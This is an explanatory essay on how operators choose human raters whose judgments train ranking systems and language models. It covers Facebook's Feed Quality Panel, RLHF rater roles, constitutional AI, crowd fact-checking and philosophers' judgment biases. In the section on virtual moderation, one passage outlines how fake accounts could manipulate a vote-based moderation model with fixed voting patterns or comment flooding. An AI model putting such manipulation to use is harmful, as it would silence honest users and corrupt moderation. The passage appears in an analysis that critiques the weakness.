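# Choosing the raters whose judgments train a ranking system

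## How a panel's judgments become a ranking

A ranking system sets the order in which people see items such as posts in a social media feed, web search results or videos in an app. Most large ranking systems learn from behaviour. They estimate what a user will click, like, share or keep watching, and put those items first. Some also learn from stated opinion. The company or body that runs the ranking (the operator) asks a panel of people (the raters) how good particular items are, then trains a statistical model (the predictor) to estimate what the raters would say about items they never saw. Each rating serves as a ground-truth judgment, meaning that the predictor is trained to reproduce it as the correct answer.

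Google had human raters checking search results as far back as 2005, according to MarTech's *Facebook’s Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide*, and Microsoft ran a similar programme. Developers of language models now depend on raters too. They pay people to compare a model's answers, then they train the model towards the preferred ones. In all these cases the opinions of a small group shape what a far larger group sees. How much the choice of raters matters depends on how the system turns their ratings into a ranked list. Facebook's News Feed is a fairly well-documented case.

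### The Feed Quality Panel

By 2014 Facebook had plenty of data on what its users did, but its staff had come to distrust some of it. In The Next Web's *Facebook is improving the News Feed by directly questioning real-life testers* (2015), a News Feed manager compared the problem to bringing someone doughnuts, which they will nearly always eat even though they might have preferred something else. Fortune (2017) described a gap between each user's "behavioral" and "aspirational" selves. Users told Facebook in surveys that they liked news better than frivolous posts, then clicked almost entirely on baby photos and funny videos. People also love some posts without ever interacting with them, as Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, pointed out in a Slate article that Carrigan quotes at length in *the rise of human centred data science at facebook*. A formula based only on likes and clicks would push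 such posts down.

In August 2014 Facebook began paying about 30 people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to work through their own feeds and report on them. By January 2015 the group had grown to 600 people across the United States. Beck writes in *Facebook Is Using Humans To Improve News Feed Quality* that they spent four hours a day on the task, answering eight questions about each story and writing a paragraph about how it made them feel. According to the Slate article, Facebook called the location a "historical accident" of a pilot project with a subcontractor, so Knoxville was not chosen for being typical. The article also puts the first group at several hundred people, well above Beck's figure of about 30.

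In July 2015 Time reported that Facebook's panel had 30 contract workers in Knoxville and about 700 reviewers elsewhere in the country. A typical panelist rated 60 stories a day from 1 to 5, then put the feed in his or her preferred order. Facebook measured the distance between that order and its own with what it called a transposition score. In an interview later that year, Worth's *Facebook’s Adam Mosseri*, Mosseri said his team tried to reduce this distance. The panel then had roughly a thousand paid members in the United States, Indonesia and Brazil. By February 2016 over a thousand people were rating their feeds daily, and Facebook was surveying tens of thousands more each day, according to two of its engineers (Zhang and Chen, *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*).

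At first, engineers read the raters' written explanations at weekly meetings and changed the ranking formula by hand. Time credits the panel and related user research with a change in April 2015 that favoured posts by close friends, and with another in June that counted the time a user spent reading. When the team tested a new version of the ranking, it checked whether likes and shares went up and whether the new order came closer to the raters' order. After the update that Zhang and Chen announced, News Feed would also estimate the probability that a user would want a story near the top. It would rank on that estimate together with the probability that the user would like, comment on, click or share the story. A predicted opinion could then move a post up or down even for users who had never rated anything.

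The panelists in Knoxville rated their own feeds, not strangers' feeds. Facebook then applied to everyone else the pattern it found between high ratings and things it could easily observe, such as how often a user wrote to the person who posted.

### From a rating to a score

The operator first has to write a question, and small changes in the question change what the system favours. In 2016 Facebook asked, "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?" Gupta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* describes surveys added in 2019 that asked, "Is this post worth your time?" A person may well have wanted to see a joke without thinking it was worth their time.

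The operator then recruits raters and collects their judgments, which are supposed to stand for those of a target population. Facebook told Time that its panel was representative of its American users. That may have been true on the characteristics Facebook checked, but people who are free to rate posts for four hours a day are unusual in at least that respect.

When several raters have judged the same item, the operator also needs an aggregation rule to turn their answers into one label or score. In a personal feed, there is often only one rater per story, and the predictor combines the answers by fitting a single pattern to all of them. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) shows two choices that operators make at this stage. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos to rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale of 1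 to 5. It gives some responses more weight than others to correct for differences in who saw the survey and who answered it. It also groups the five possible ratings into two classes, which makes them easier to model but loses distinctions such as the one between a 1 and a 2.

Meta's main ranking model already estimates what each viewer will do with each video. The company trained a small additional model that takes those estimates, along with some new features, and outputs the probability that the viewer would be satisfied. Tested against real survey answers, this model was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the earlier rule of thumb. Its precision was 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it marked as a good match were not, by the viewer's own answer. Its recall was 66.1%, so it missed about a third of the videos that viewers did find a good match. In a randomised test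 on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. These are the company's own figures, and the same survey supplied both the training data and the measure of success in the randomised test. The figures are decent evidence that the system moved towards its target, but they don't show whether the target was the right one.

The last step is arithmetic. Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee, describes the usual form. The system gives each item a set of predictions, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

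score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(hide) + w₄ × P(high rating)

P stands for the predicted probability that this viewer would take the action, or would rate the item highly if asked. Unwelcome actions such as hiding a post get negative weights. With invented numbers, two posts competing for the same place might look like this:

| | Weight | Funny video | Long news article |
|---|---|---|---|
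| P(like) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| P(comment) | 4 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| P(hide) | −10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| P(high rating) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| **Score** | | **0.40** | **0.45** |

On behaviour alone, the video scores 0.30 and the article 0.10. Adding the rating term puts the article ahead, but only because the rating has a weight above 0.4. At a lower weight, the video would still rank first despite the panel's ratings. If the operator had recruited different people, and a predictor trained on their answers had estimated the article's chance of a high rating at 0.45, the article's score would have dropped to about 0.33 and the video would have ranked first again.

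Both the panel and the weight affect the ranking, and the raters control neither. Eckles says managers sometimes set the weights on judgment alone and often run experiments to see how different weights affect the measures they care about. For example, they might maximise an index of meaningful social interaction while keeping revenue above a minimum.

### Quick judgments and considered ones

A click takes a fraction of a second, while a Feed Quality panelist spent about four minutes on each story (four hours for 60 stories). Some questions need far longer, and a reflective judgment, the answer someone reaches after research and thought, can differ a good deal from their first reaction. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, give the example of a student looking for video lectures. A lecture may seem useful at first but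 turn out to be full of errors once somebody tracks down its sources. The student would prefer recommendations based on the careful check, but popularity figures mostly reflect first impressions.

*Predicting Slow Judgments*, the web page for a project that the research organisation Ought ran with a group at Oxford University, estimates that a single slow judgment could take five hours. The team's idea was to collect a few slow judgments and many fast ones, and let an algorithm learn when the fast answer is a good substitute for the slow one.

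The study used two tasks. In the first, people compared quantities without looking anything up (does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg?). In the second, they judged whether a politician's statement was true. They could search the web, and the fact-checking site Politifact's verdicts served as the right answers. Each person gave a probability three times. For the estimation questions, they had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. For the political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people, mostly volunteers from social media, made about 25,000 judgments.

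The algorithms had to predict each person's own slow answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The team scored them by mean squared error, which is the average over all test cases of the squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities. Answering 50% every time gave an error of 0.138 on the estimation questions and 0.137 on the political ones. The best algorithm reduced these to 0.098 and 0.123. The team then hid 97% of the slow answers from the training data, to imitate an operator who can collect only a few, and the lowest errors rose to 0.112 and 0.127.

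Most of the slow labels could therefore be dropped without ruining the predictions, but the predictions were not very good to begin with, especially on politics. The paper acknowledges that its dataset was inadequate. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones by a smaller margin than hoped, so the experiment barely tested the hard case, in which reflection overturns the first impression. The algorithms also could not distinguish real differences between people from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, and the best-performing method ignored both who was answering and how the questions were worded. It pooled everyone's answers to the same question. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models of the time could not learn which questions people would find difficult. Current models would very likely do better at that, but they would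 not make up for having so little data on each person. This matters for panels because a predictor that has seen only a handful of judgments from each rater will struggle to learn how the raters differ, and will tend to output something like the panel's average.

Evans and colleagues suggested switching to questions that ask for a personal assessment, where people have more to disagree about. They had tried asking researchers how useful particular machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

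A thousand raters working four hours a day can produce 60,000 ratings a day if each takes four minutes, but only 800 if each takes five hours. If the operator wants five people to rate every item, to see whether they agree, those 800 ratings cover 160 items. On Time's figures for 2015, nearly a billion people used Facebook daily and the average user looked at about 300 posts, which comes to about 300 billion views a day. That is one rating for every five million views at four minutes per rating, and one for every 375 million at five hours. Practically every position in every feed is therefore an extrapolation, and the more thought an operator asks of its raters, the fewer of them there are and the more each one's habits affect the predictions. If those few judge differently from the people they represent (selection bias), the predictor carries that difference into everyone's feed. Perhaps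 longer reflection would also bring raters closer to agreement, which would make a small panel less risky, but that would need separate evidence.

Meta's recent surveys, by contrast, ask many people for very little. The video survey asks a single question in the middle of a viewing session and collects thousands of answers a day. Those answers are closer to immediate reactions than the Knoxville paragraphs were, or than answers to the surveys Gupta described in 2021 as mostly falling outside the immediate reaction to a post. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms: questionnaire answers are sparse and high quality, behavioural signals are dense, and the ranking has to use the dense signals while staying aligned with the sparse answers.

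Outsiders can't easily tell how much large platforms rely on ratings. Meta says it uses predicted survey answers to give videos of high interest a "modest boost" and to demote those of low interest. Its public description of its main feed, *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists predictions of behaviour, such as how likely a user is to scroll past a post or follow a link to another website, but no predicted ratings. Meta describes these as only some of the significant predictions, so the omission is weak evidence that the feed doesn't use ratings. Eckles noted in 2021, based on press reports, that TikTok's formula apparently used no survey data.

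### What a rater is there to do

This procedure does not explain why a rater's opinion should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, addresses that question for language models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training such models on human ratings. As with the feed, people compare outputs, a rule combines their answers, and a predictor learns to score outputs nobody has rated. Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater might have. Under *extension*, raters apply the operator's own judgment to cases the operator has no time for. Under *evidence*, they inform the operator about a fact, either about the world or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they decide by right, as representatives of the public.

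The difference shows when the operator disagrees with a rating. If the rater's job is extension, the rating is by definition a mistake, and the operator can overrule it. If the rating is evidence, the operator ought to weigh it and would be irrational to ignore it. If the rater has authority, the operator has a reason to act on the rating even while convinced that it is wrong. Coyne does not think a single paid rater has this authority. A group might acquire it if its members are chosen at random or to be representative, and if the operator has agreed to be bound by their judgments.

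Each role calls for a different panel and a different way of handling its answers. Coyne's recommendations come to roughly this:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People likely to reproduce the operator's verdicts | People with relevant knowledge | A representative group, or good judges of local opinion | A random, representative draw |
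| Instructions | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, is this true?" | "Would most people find this offensive?" | "Should the system be able to produce this?" |
| Validation | Agreement with the operator's own answers, or among raters | Agreement among raters | Neither | Neither |
| Aggregation | One verdict, usually | One verdict, usually | The share of raters on each side | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

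Operators can most easily go wrong on the validation row. Agreement among raters is a common test of quality, and it makes sense if there is one right answer. If the raters are there to show what a divided public thinks, disagreement is part of the finding, and an operator that drops the outliers is deleting data. How to aggregate the judgments also depends on what the raters are there to do. Suppose six raters out of ten call a post offensive. "Offensive" is a reasonable label if they are checking the post against company policy, and the four dissents are noise, but if they are measuring community opinion, the correct result is 60%.

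Raters can serve as both evidence and authority. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how the court selects them. Raters can't serve as both extension and authority, because an operator that picks raters for agreeing with it, and overrules them when they don't, can't justifiably say that the public decided. Coyne worries that responsibility for bad outputs then appears to pass to the raters while the operator keeps control. Coyne also suspects that raters often disagree with one another partly because vague instructions leave them guessing whose standard to apply. This is plausible but still a conjecture, and Coyne calls for experiments on how design choices affect what raters do.

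In this scheme, the Feed Quality Panel was a source of evidence about preferences. Facebook asked panelists what they themselves wanted to see, claimed that they were representative of its users, and kept control of the formula. The panel's value in that role depended almost entirely on how closely it resembled the users, so its accidental start in one Tennessee city matters. It would have mattered much less if the panel's job had been to apply a written policy.

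Coyne would let the role vary with the question. Deciding whether a medication dose is correct requires people with the relevant knowledge, while deciding whether a song lyric is offensive requires a reading of community opinion. A chatbot's tone of voice is largely its maker's business, but Coyne thinks the public should have a binding say on whether the chatbot should take a side on a politically contested matter. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing about a question and no independent standard settles it, evidence can't decide it, so the choice is between the operator's judgment and the public's.

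## The case for the operator's own judgment

When evidence can't settle a question, someone still has to decide, and the operator is the obvious candidate because it already runs the system. Raters in the extension role make these decisions on the operator's behalf, much as a deputy editor picks stories while the editor is away, and the operator chooses them for their ability to do so.

### Ownership, consistency and responsibility

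A newspaper's editors choose its front page, and hardly anyone thinks they should poll readers instead. The BBC similarly regards its online recommendations as editorial choices at scale. Click rates are a poor measure of impartiality or breadth, so its data scientists built an internal tool in which staff can rate recommended items on a purpose-made scale, and a recommender has to meet a benchmark of editorial acceptance. The BBC has an easier job than a social network, though. It makes or commissions everything it recommends, so its editors have vetted each item before ranking starts.

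Coyne bases the operator's claim on ownership. A company that builds a language model has a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech, since the model talks to people in the company's name. Coyne therefore leaves a chatbot's tone largely to its maker. The company's interest counts for much less on other matters. The argument seems weaker still for a social media feed, which mostly carries other people's words.

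Consistency is a more practical argument. Suppose two raters disagree about whether swearing makes a post unfit for a wide audience. If each follows their own view, the predictor learns a blend of two standards, and nobody can tell the author which rule the post broke. If both apply the operator's policy, one of them has made a mistake, which the operator can find and correct.

Selection bias also matters much less when raters only apply a policy, and the operator can check for it by rating a sample of items itself. The operator has no similarly easy way to check a panel meant to represent a billion users.

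Users may not recognise a policy in the way it is applied, even if it is applied consistently. In a survey of 798 users of r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, respondents mostly supported the rules but were much less happy with how the moderators applied them. The estimated correlation between community opinion and moderators' decisions was between 0.14 and 0.45, depending on the rule. It was only slightly higher when users were trying to predict the moderators' decisions.

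The last argument is that the operator can't shift the blame when something goes wrong. If its raters merely carry out its policy, it can't say that it deferred to experts or to the public. Coyne sees this as an advantage, because spreading the decision around can leave nobody responsible for the harm. But the operator has to admit that the standard is its own, and operators that credit their raters with the decision don't. Somebody must also be able to hold the operator to account. The BBC has a Royal Charter and a regulator, but many operators face much weaker checks.

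### Predicting one person's verdicts

An operator could in principle rely on one trusted person instead of a panel. Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed this for online discussions and called it virtual moderation. A trusted moderator judges a small share of the comments, while ordinary users vote as usual. A model learns to predict the moderator's verdicts from the votes, then shows or hides the remaining comments based on its predictions.

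The model uses votes only as evidence of the moderator's opinion. Suppose the moderator approves half of all comments, but approves 90% of those that Ann upvotes and 50% of those that Bob upvotes. Ann's upvote is then good evidence that the moderator would approve a comment, and Bob's is no evidence either way, so one upvote from Ann can outweigh twenty from people like Bob. Christiano relied on votes because he thought the machine learning of the time was nowhere near able to judge a comment from its text, and because people could learn to game any textual features it used. The scheme doesn't work if users' votes carry no useful information.

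One reader described how an attacker could manipulate the model. The attacker opens several fake accounts and finds or writes comments that the moderator is sure to hide. The accounts vote on these comments in a fixed pattern, with the first always voting up, the second always down, and so on. Once the model has learned to associate this pattern with hidden comments, the attacker repeats it on a good comment to get it hidden.

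Christiano replied with a result from learning theory. Over any fixed series of comments, a suitable algorithm predicts nearly as well as the best predictor in its class, which is at least as good as one that ignores the fake accounts. False votes therefore can't do much damage on average. The reader then suggested flooding the forum with mediocre machine-written comments until honest users tired of voting on them, leaving the model only fake votes to learn from. Christiano agreed that his scheme gave attackers a reason to do this. But he thought that anyone who could post without limit could ruin a forum under any system, and that the remedy was to limit fake accounts, for example by charging a small fee or relying on real-world relationships.

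The objection seems to deserve more weight than the reply gives it. A guarantee about average error does little to protect the person whose comment the attacker wanted to hide, and flooding a forum with plausible text has become far easier since 2016. Still, the stakes on a small forum are low, and Christiano makes a fair point that existing voting systems were already insecure.

In one variant of the scheme, users bet money on what the moderator would decide, and the betting odds replace the model. Its designer wanted to use this variant only for obvious cases such as spam and scams. He thought votes in more subjective cases should show what the community thinks of a post, whereas bets show only what people expect the moderator to think.

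### How well can other people do it?

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, published in 2019, describes an experiment that tested whether people could predict a trusted researcher's conclusions. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in non-fiction books, picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution and spent three minutes on each to record a first guess. Nineteen forecasters, many of them from circles close to the organisers, then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each. They didn't know which claims she would research, so they had a reason to try hard on all of them. She judged eight, chosen at random, in six hours.

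The organisers averaged the forecasts and scored them on a logarithmic scale, where zero is perfect. The forecasters scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happened. Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses scored about −4, comparable to giving such an event a 5% chance. Her considered view was therefore often far from her first one, but other people could still predict it fairly well.

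A combined forecast cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* puts the forecasts' benefit per unit of cost at about 73% of hers, which implies that they supplied a little under nine-tenths of the information her research did. Any advantage would have to come from scale. She could judge ten claims out of a hundred while the forecasters covered them all, but the organisers would have to raise the rewards in proportion. Fewer forecasters might also be enough, since most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each question, though that could be because one of the best forecasters usually went first.

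Paid workers from an online platform did much worse. They also scored around −4, and on the organisers' measure of value they did worse than Van Nostrand's first guesses. The comparison wasn't fair, because nobody told them whose judgment they were predicting and they put in less effort. But predicting someone's judgment may well be easier for people who know how that person thinks. If so, an operator that wants accurate copies of its own judgment would tend to recruit people much like its staff.

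The experiment was small, and the organisers described it as an exploration. Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and models, with their opinions removed, before reaching her verdicts, so this material may have pushed her towards their predictions. Her verdicts were also the only standard of accuracy, so if she was wrong about the industrial revolution, a forecaster who predicted her verdicts accurately was wrong too.

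### Screening raters at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI used this approach to train InstructGPT, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), it hired 40 raters through the labour platforms Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants had to flag sensitive text, rank a model's outputs and write their own answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists their flexible cut-offs, which included 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. During the work, the researchers gave the raters written instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

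The researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, "as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to those of OpenAI. In its own announcement, OpenAI named its customers and its usage policies as further influences, and said that none of this guarantees a match with the preferences of any broader group.

The training worked well by its own standard. Human evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The evaluators included the original raters and a second group.

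The design wasn't entirely consistent, however. Coyne points out that OpenAI asked applicants how well they could identify speech sensitive for different groups, which makes sense if the raters are supposed to know things the researchers don't. In its instructions, OpenAI also asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to use.

By 2024 this kind of screening was common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with experts and agreement with fellow raters as the two standard criteria for keeping a rater. But in 2022 Anthropic did not filter its raters by agreement, and told them to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

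Google's search raters also follow a company standard, which Google publishes. They grade the quality of a page and, separately, how well a result meets the searcher's need. Google instructs them to set aside their personal opinions and political views. It uses the grades to evaluate its ranking, but a poor grade does not directly lower that page's ranking.

Google also asks raters in its guidelines to reflect the cultural norms of the place they are rating for, which sounds more like reporting on a community than copying Google's judgment. This is consistent with Coyne's account, because an operator's own standard may be to follow local opinion. The operator should then choose raters who know that opinion well, even if they have little in common with its staff.

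### Replacing most of the raters with a document

Language models let an operator apply a standard with far fewer raters. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) explains that an operator can now write down its policy and ask a model whether a message breaks it, with no human ratings for that task. Unlike virtual moderation, this method doesn't depend on votes, so attackers can't manipulate it with fake voting patterns. They can still try to word their posts to fool the model.

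The best-known version in language model training is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a set of principles, and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. These judgments replace human ratings. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has repeatedly revised its equivalent, the Model Spec. Both companies use models to grade answers against written principles, although training still includes human feedback.

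Having a model grade answers against written principles serves the operator's purpose rather well. The same text governs every case, grading is cheap, and outsiders can read the principles if the company publishes them. But the model still has to interpret the words. Coyne notes that when a model decides whether an answer is "harmful", it relies on a sense of the word absorbed from vast amounts of other people's writing. The operator may think it is applying its own judgment when it is partly applying theirs. The model will also tend to repeat any misreading in every similar case, whereas 40 human raters would probably have disagreed, which would have alerted the operator to the problem.

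*LLMs for online discussion moderation* suggests a partial safeguard for forums. An LLM checks each post against the host's standards, but a user can spend "override points" to publish a post that fails. Users might earn these points over time or through well-received posts, or in effect bet that a human moderator would overrule the model.

### A few people deciding for many

Coyne warns that relying on the operator's own judgment risks elitism and paternalism, because it gives an arbitrary few the power to decide for everyone. Screening raters for agreement makes this worse, since it removes the people most likely to notice that the operator's standard suits some users badly. With AI graders, only the people who draft the principles may have this power.

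The usual defence of relying on the operator's own judgment is that users can leave. This is a good defence for a blog or a small forum, where people can read something else if a moderator hides too much, and where the moderator's taste may be the reason they came. Virtual moderation might even let dissatisfied users stay, since Christiano's longer-term idea was to give each user a personalised view of the discussion.

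The reply that users can leave gets weaker as leaving gets harder. Someone who leaves Facebook also leaves behind the friends who stay, and no competitor can show those friends' posts under a different ranking policy. Users also need to know what they are objecting to, but they don't see the posts ranked too low to appear in their feeds. Moving to a rival doesn't help if the rival applies much the same standard.

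Even when users force a change, it may not be because individuals left. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) describes how more than 2,000 Reddit communities went on strike in July 2015 and the company met their demands. Reddit depended on the volunteers who moderated those communities, which gave them leverage that an ordinary reader closing an account doesn't have.

And some of the people affected can't protect themselves by leaving. A shopkeeper whose website drops in Google's results can switch to another search engine, but the customers will still be using Google.

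## The case for the most competent judges

Raters can tell an operator that it is mistaken if their judgments count as evidence, but not if they only copy the operator's judgment. It therefore makes sense to ask the people most likely to be right. On difficult or sensitive subjects, Coyne might even exclude everyone else. Philosophers have long made a similar argument about taste and morality, where it is less clear what being right means.

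### Hume, Mill and Rawls on qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume tried to explain how one opinion of a poem can be better than another if beauty is a feeling in the reader and not a property of the poem. He answered that some features of a work naturally please people whose faculties are in good order, much as a healthy eye in daylight sees an object's true colour. A true judge has good sense, a taste fine enough to notice small details, practice with the kind of work in question, experience comparing better and worse examples, and freedom from prejudice. Hume thought such people were rare and took their joint verdict as the standard of taste. He also wanted judges to go over an important work more than once, because some works please at first but soon lose their appeal.

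John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). People who know both of two pleasures judge which is more valuable. If nearly all of them prefer one, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is the better kind. If they disagree, the majority decides. For a video app, this test would rule out a rater who has watched thousands of short clips but never a full documentary.

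Many people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the one Mill considered lower. Mill argued that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher one through lack of use. This may be true of some people, but if he treats choosing the lower pleasure as a sign of incompetence, his test can only favor the higher one.

The American philosopher John Rawls tried to avoid this kind of circle in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), an early version of the method he later called reflective equilibrium. He set four conditions for a competent moral judge:

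1. The judge has at least normal intelligence.
2. The judge knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and also knows the particular facts of the case.
3. The judge is reasonable, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and trying to correct for personal bias.
4. The judge understands the interests in conflict, from direct experience where possible and otherwise through imagination, and gives each one the care it would get if it were the judge's own.

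Competent people still make careless or self-interested judgments, so Rawls added seven conditions for a considered judgment:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that isn't especially difficult.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
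5. The judge feels certain.
6. The judgment is stable, meaning that competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places.
7. The judge has not reached the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

These conditions would disqualify many of the ratings operators collect. For example, an operator that dismisses raters for disagreeing with their colleagues breaks the first condition for a considered judgment. The stability condition is also very strict. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest can't say, Rawls counts none of their verdicts. An operator that followed him would get cleaner data but discard the most disputed items, which are probably the ones it most needs help with.

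Rawls refused to define competent judges by the conclusions they reach. One reason for accepting a moral principle is that competent people's judgments fit it. If people counted as competent because they accepted the principle, their agreement would be guaranteed and would not support it. The same problem can arise with raters. OpenAI screened raters for agreement with its own researchers, which made sense because the raters were there to extend the researchers' judgment. But an operator that screened raters this way could not present their ratings as independent evidence that its policy was sound, because it had chosen them for agreeing with it.

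Rawls also objected to ideologies that reserve moral knowledge for one race, class or institution. He defined competent judges only by characteristics with a known connection to finding things out. Since he asked for no more than normal intelligence, his judges could be a fairly large and varied group, unlike Hume's.

### When numbers can replace skill

An operator can sometimes match the accuracy of better judges by using a larger number of weaker ones. The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each rater independently has the same chance of picking the correct one. If that chance is above 50%, the majority of an odd-numbered panel of three or more raters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

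Take three raters who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for other panels gives these chances that the majority is right:

| Number of raters | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 80% of the time |
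|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% | 99% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

About 39 raters who are each right 60% of the time match three experts who are each right 80% of the time. The larger panel is therefore cheaper if an expert costs more than about 13 times as much per judgment. The 40% column shows the danger of asking many people a question that most of them get wrong.

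The theorem depends heavily on raters making mistakes independently. Suppose that a quarter of the news articles a panel checks are convincing fakes, which each rater judges correctly only 15% of the time, and that each rater is right about 75% of the other articles. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15). But a panel of 101 will get almost all the ordinary articles right and almost all the convincing fakes wrong, so its accuracy will be about 75% instead of the 98% it would reach if errors were independent. Adding more raters of the same kind won't help. Experts can share errors too, especially if they trained together or rely on the same sources, and raters who discuss their answers lose some of their independence.

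### Fact-checkers against crowds

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues tested whether lay people could stand in for professionals. Three professional fact-checkers researched each of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. These averages correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

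This is an impressive result for people who hadn't read the articles, though it partly reflects how often the fact-checkers disagreed with each other. Participants who knew more about politics or did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers agreed more with the fact-checkers. Democrats also agreed with them more than Republicans did, which might mean that Democrats judged better or that the fact-checkers leaned Democratic. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the fact-checkers' ratings were its standard for good judgment.

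Later studies have had mixed results. Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, had lay people and fact-checkers evaluate 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. They collected 12,883 lay evaluations and combined them with simple voting rules and with machine learning. Neither approach matched the professionals, and both worked best when they used only evaluations from people who knew a lot about politics. But Arechar and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on COVID-19 headlines with 34,286 people in 16 countries, and the averaged lay ratings separated true headlines from false ones well in every country.

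The difficulty of the items may explain some of the difference. Lay people can often recognise a false claim that has been around for a while, but judging a story that broke yesterday may require someone who knows how to check it. Most posts in a feed are new, so the less favourable study is probably the better guide there.

### Do moral philosophers judge better?

Researchers can't compare moral judgments with a fact-checker's verdict, so they have tested whether the judgments are stable. A good judge's view of a case shouldn't depend on which other case came first. Professional philosophers ought to do well at this, since many of them discuss such cases for a living. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) argue that defending philosophers' expertise would require showing that their intuitions differ from other people's and are less affected by irrelevant factors.

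Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, presented moral dilemmas in varying order to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the push case, the bystander stops it by pushing a heavy person into its path. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share of each group that rated the two actions as equally good or bad:

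| Group | Switch case first | Push case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People's opinions of the push case are fairly firm. Many who see it first then judge the switch case more harshly to match. Philosophers did this at least as much as everyone else.

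Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, and asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case. This half also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the first dilemma as the other participants (a median of 98 seconds instead of 49), but the order of the cases affected their ratings just as much. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of the switch case across all participants was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second.

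Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in response to a disaster. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble. When it described equivalent outcomes as lives saved, only 32% did. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers endorsed a related moral principle (62% in one order and 46% in the other), but that result did not hold up in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%.

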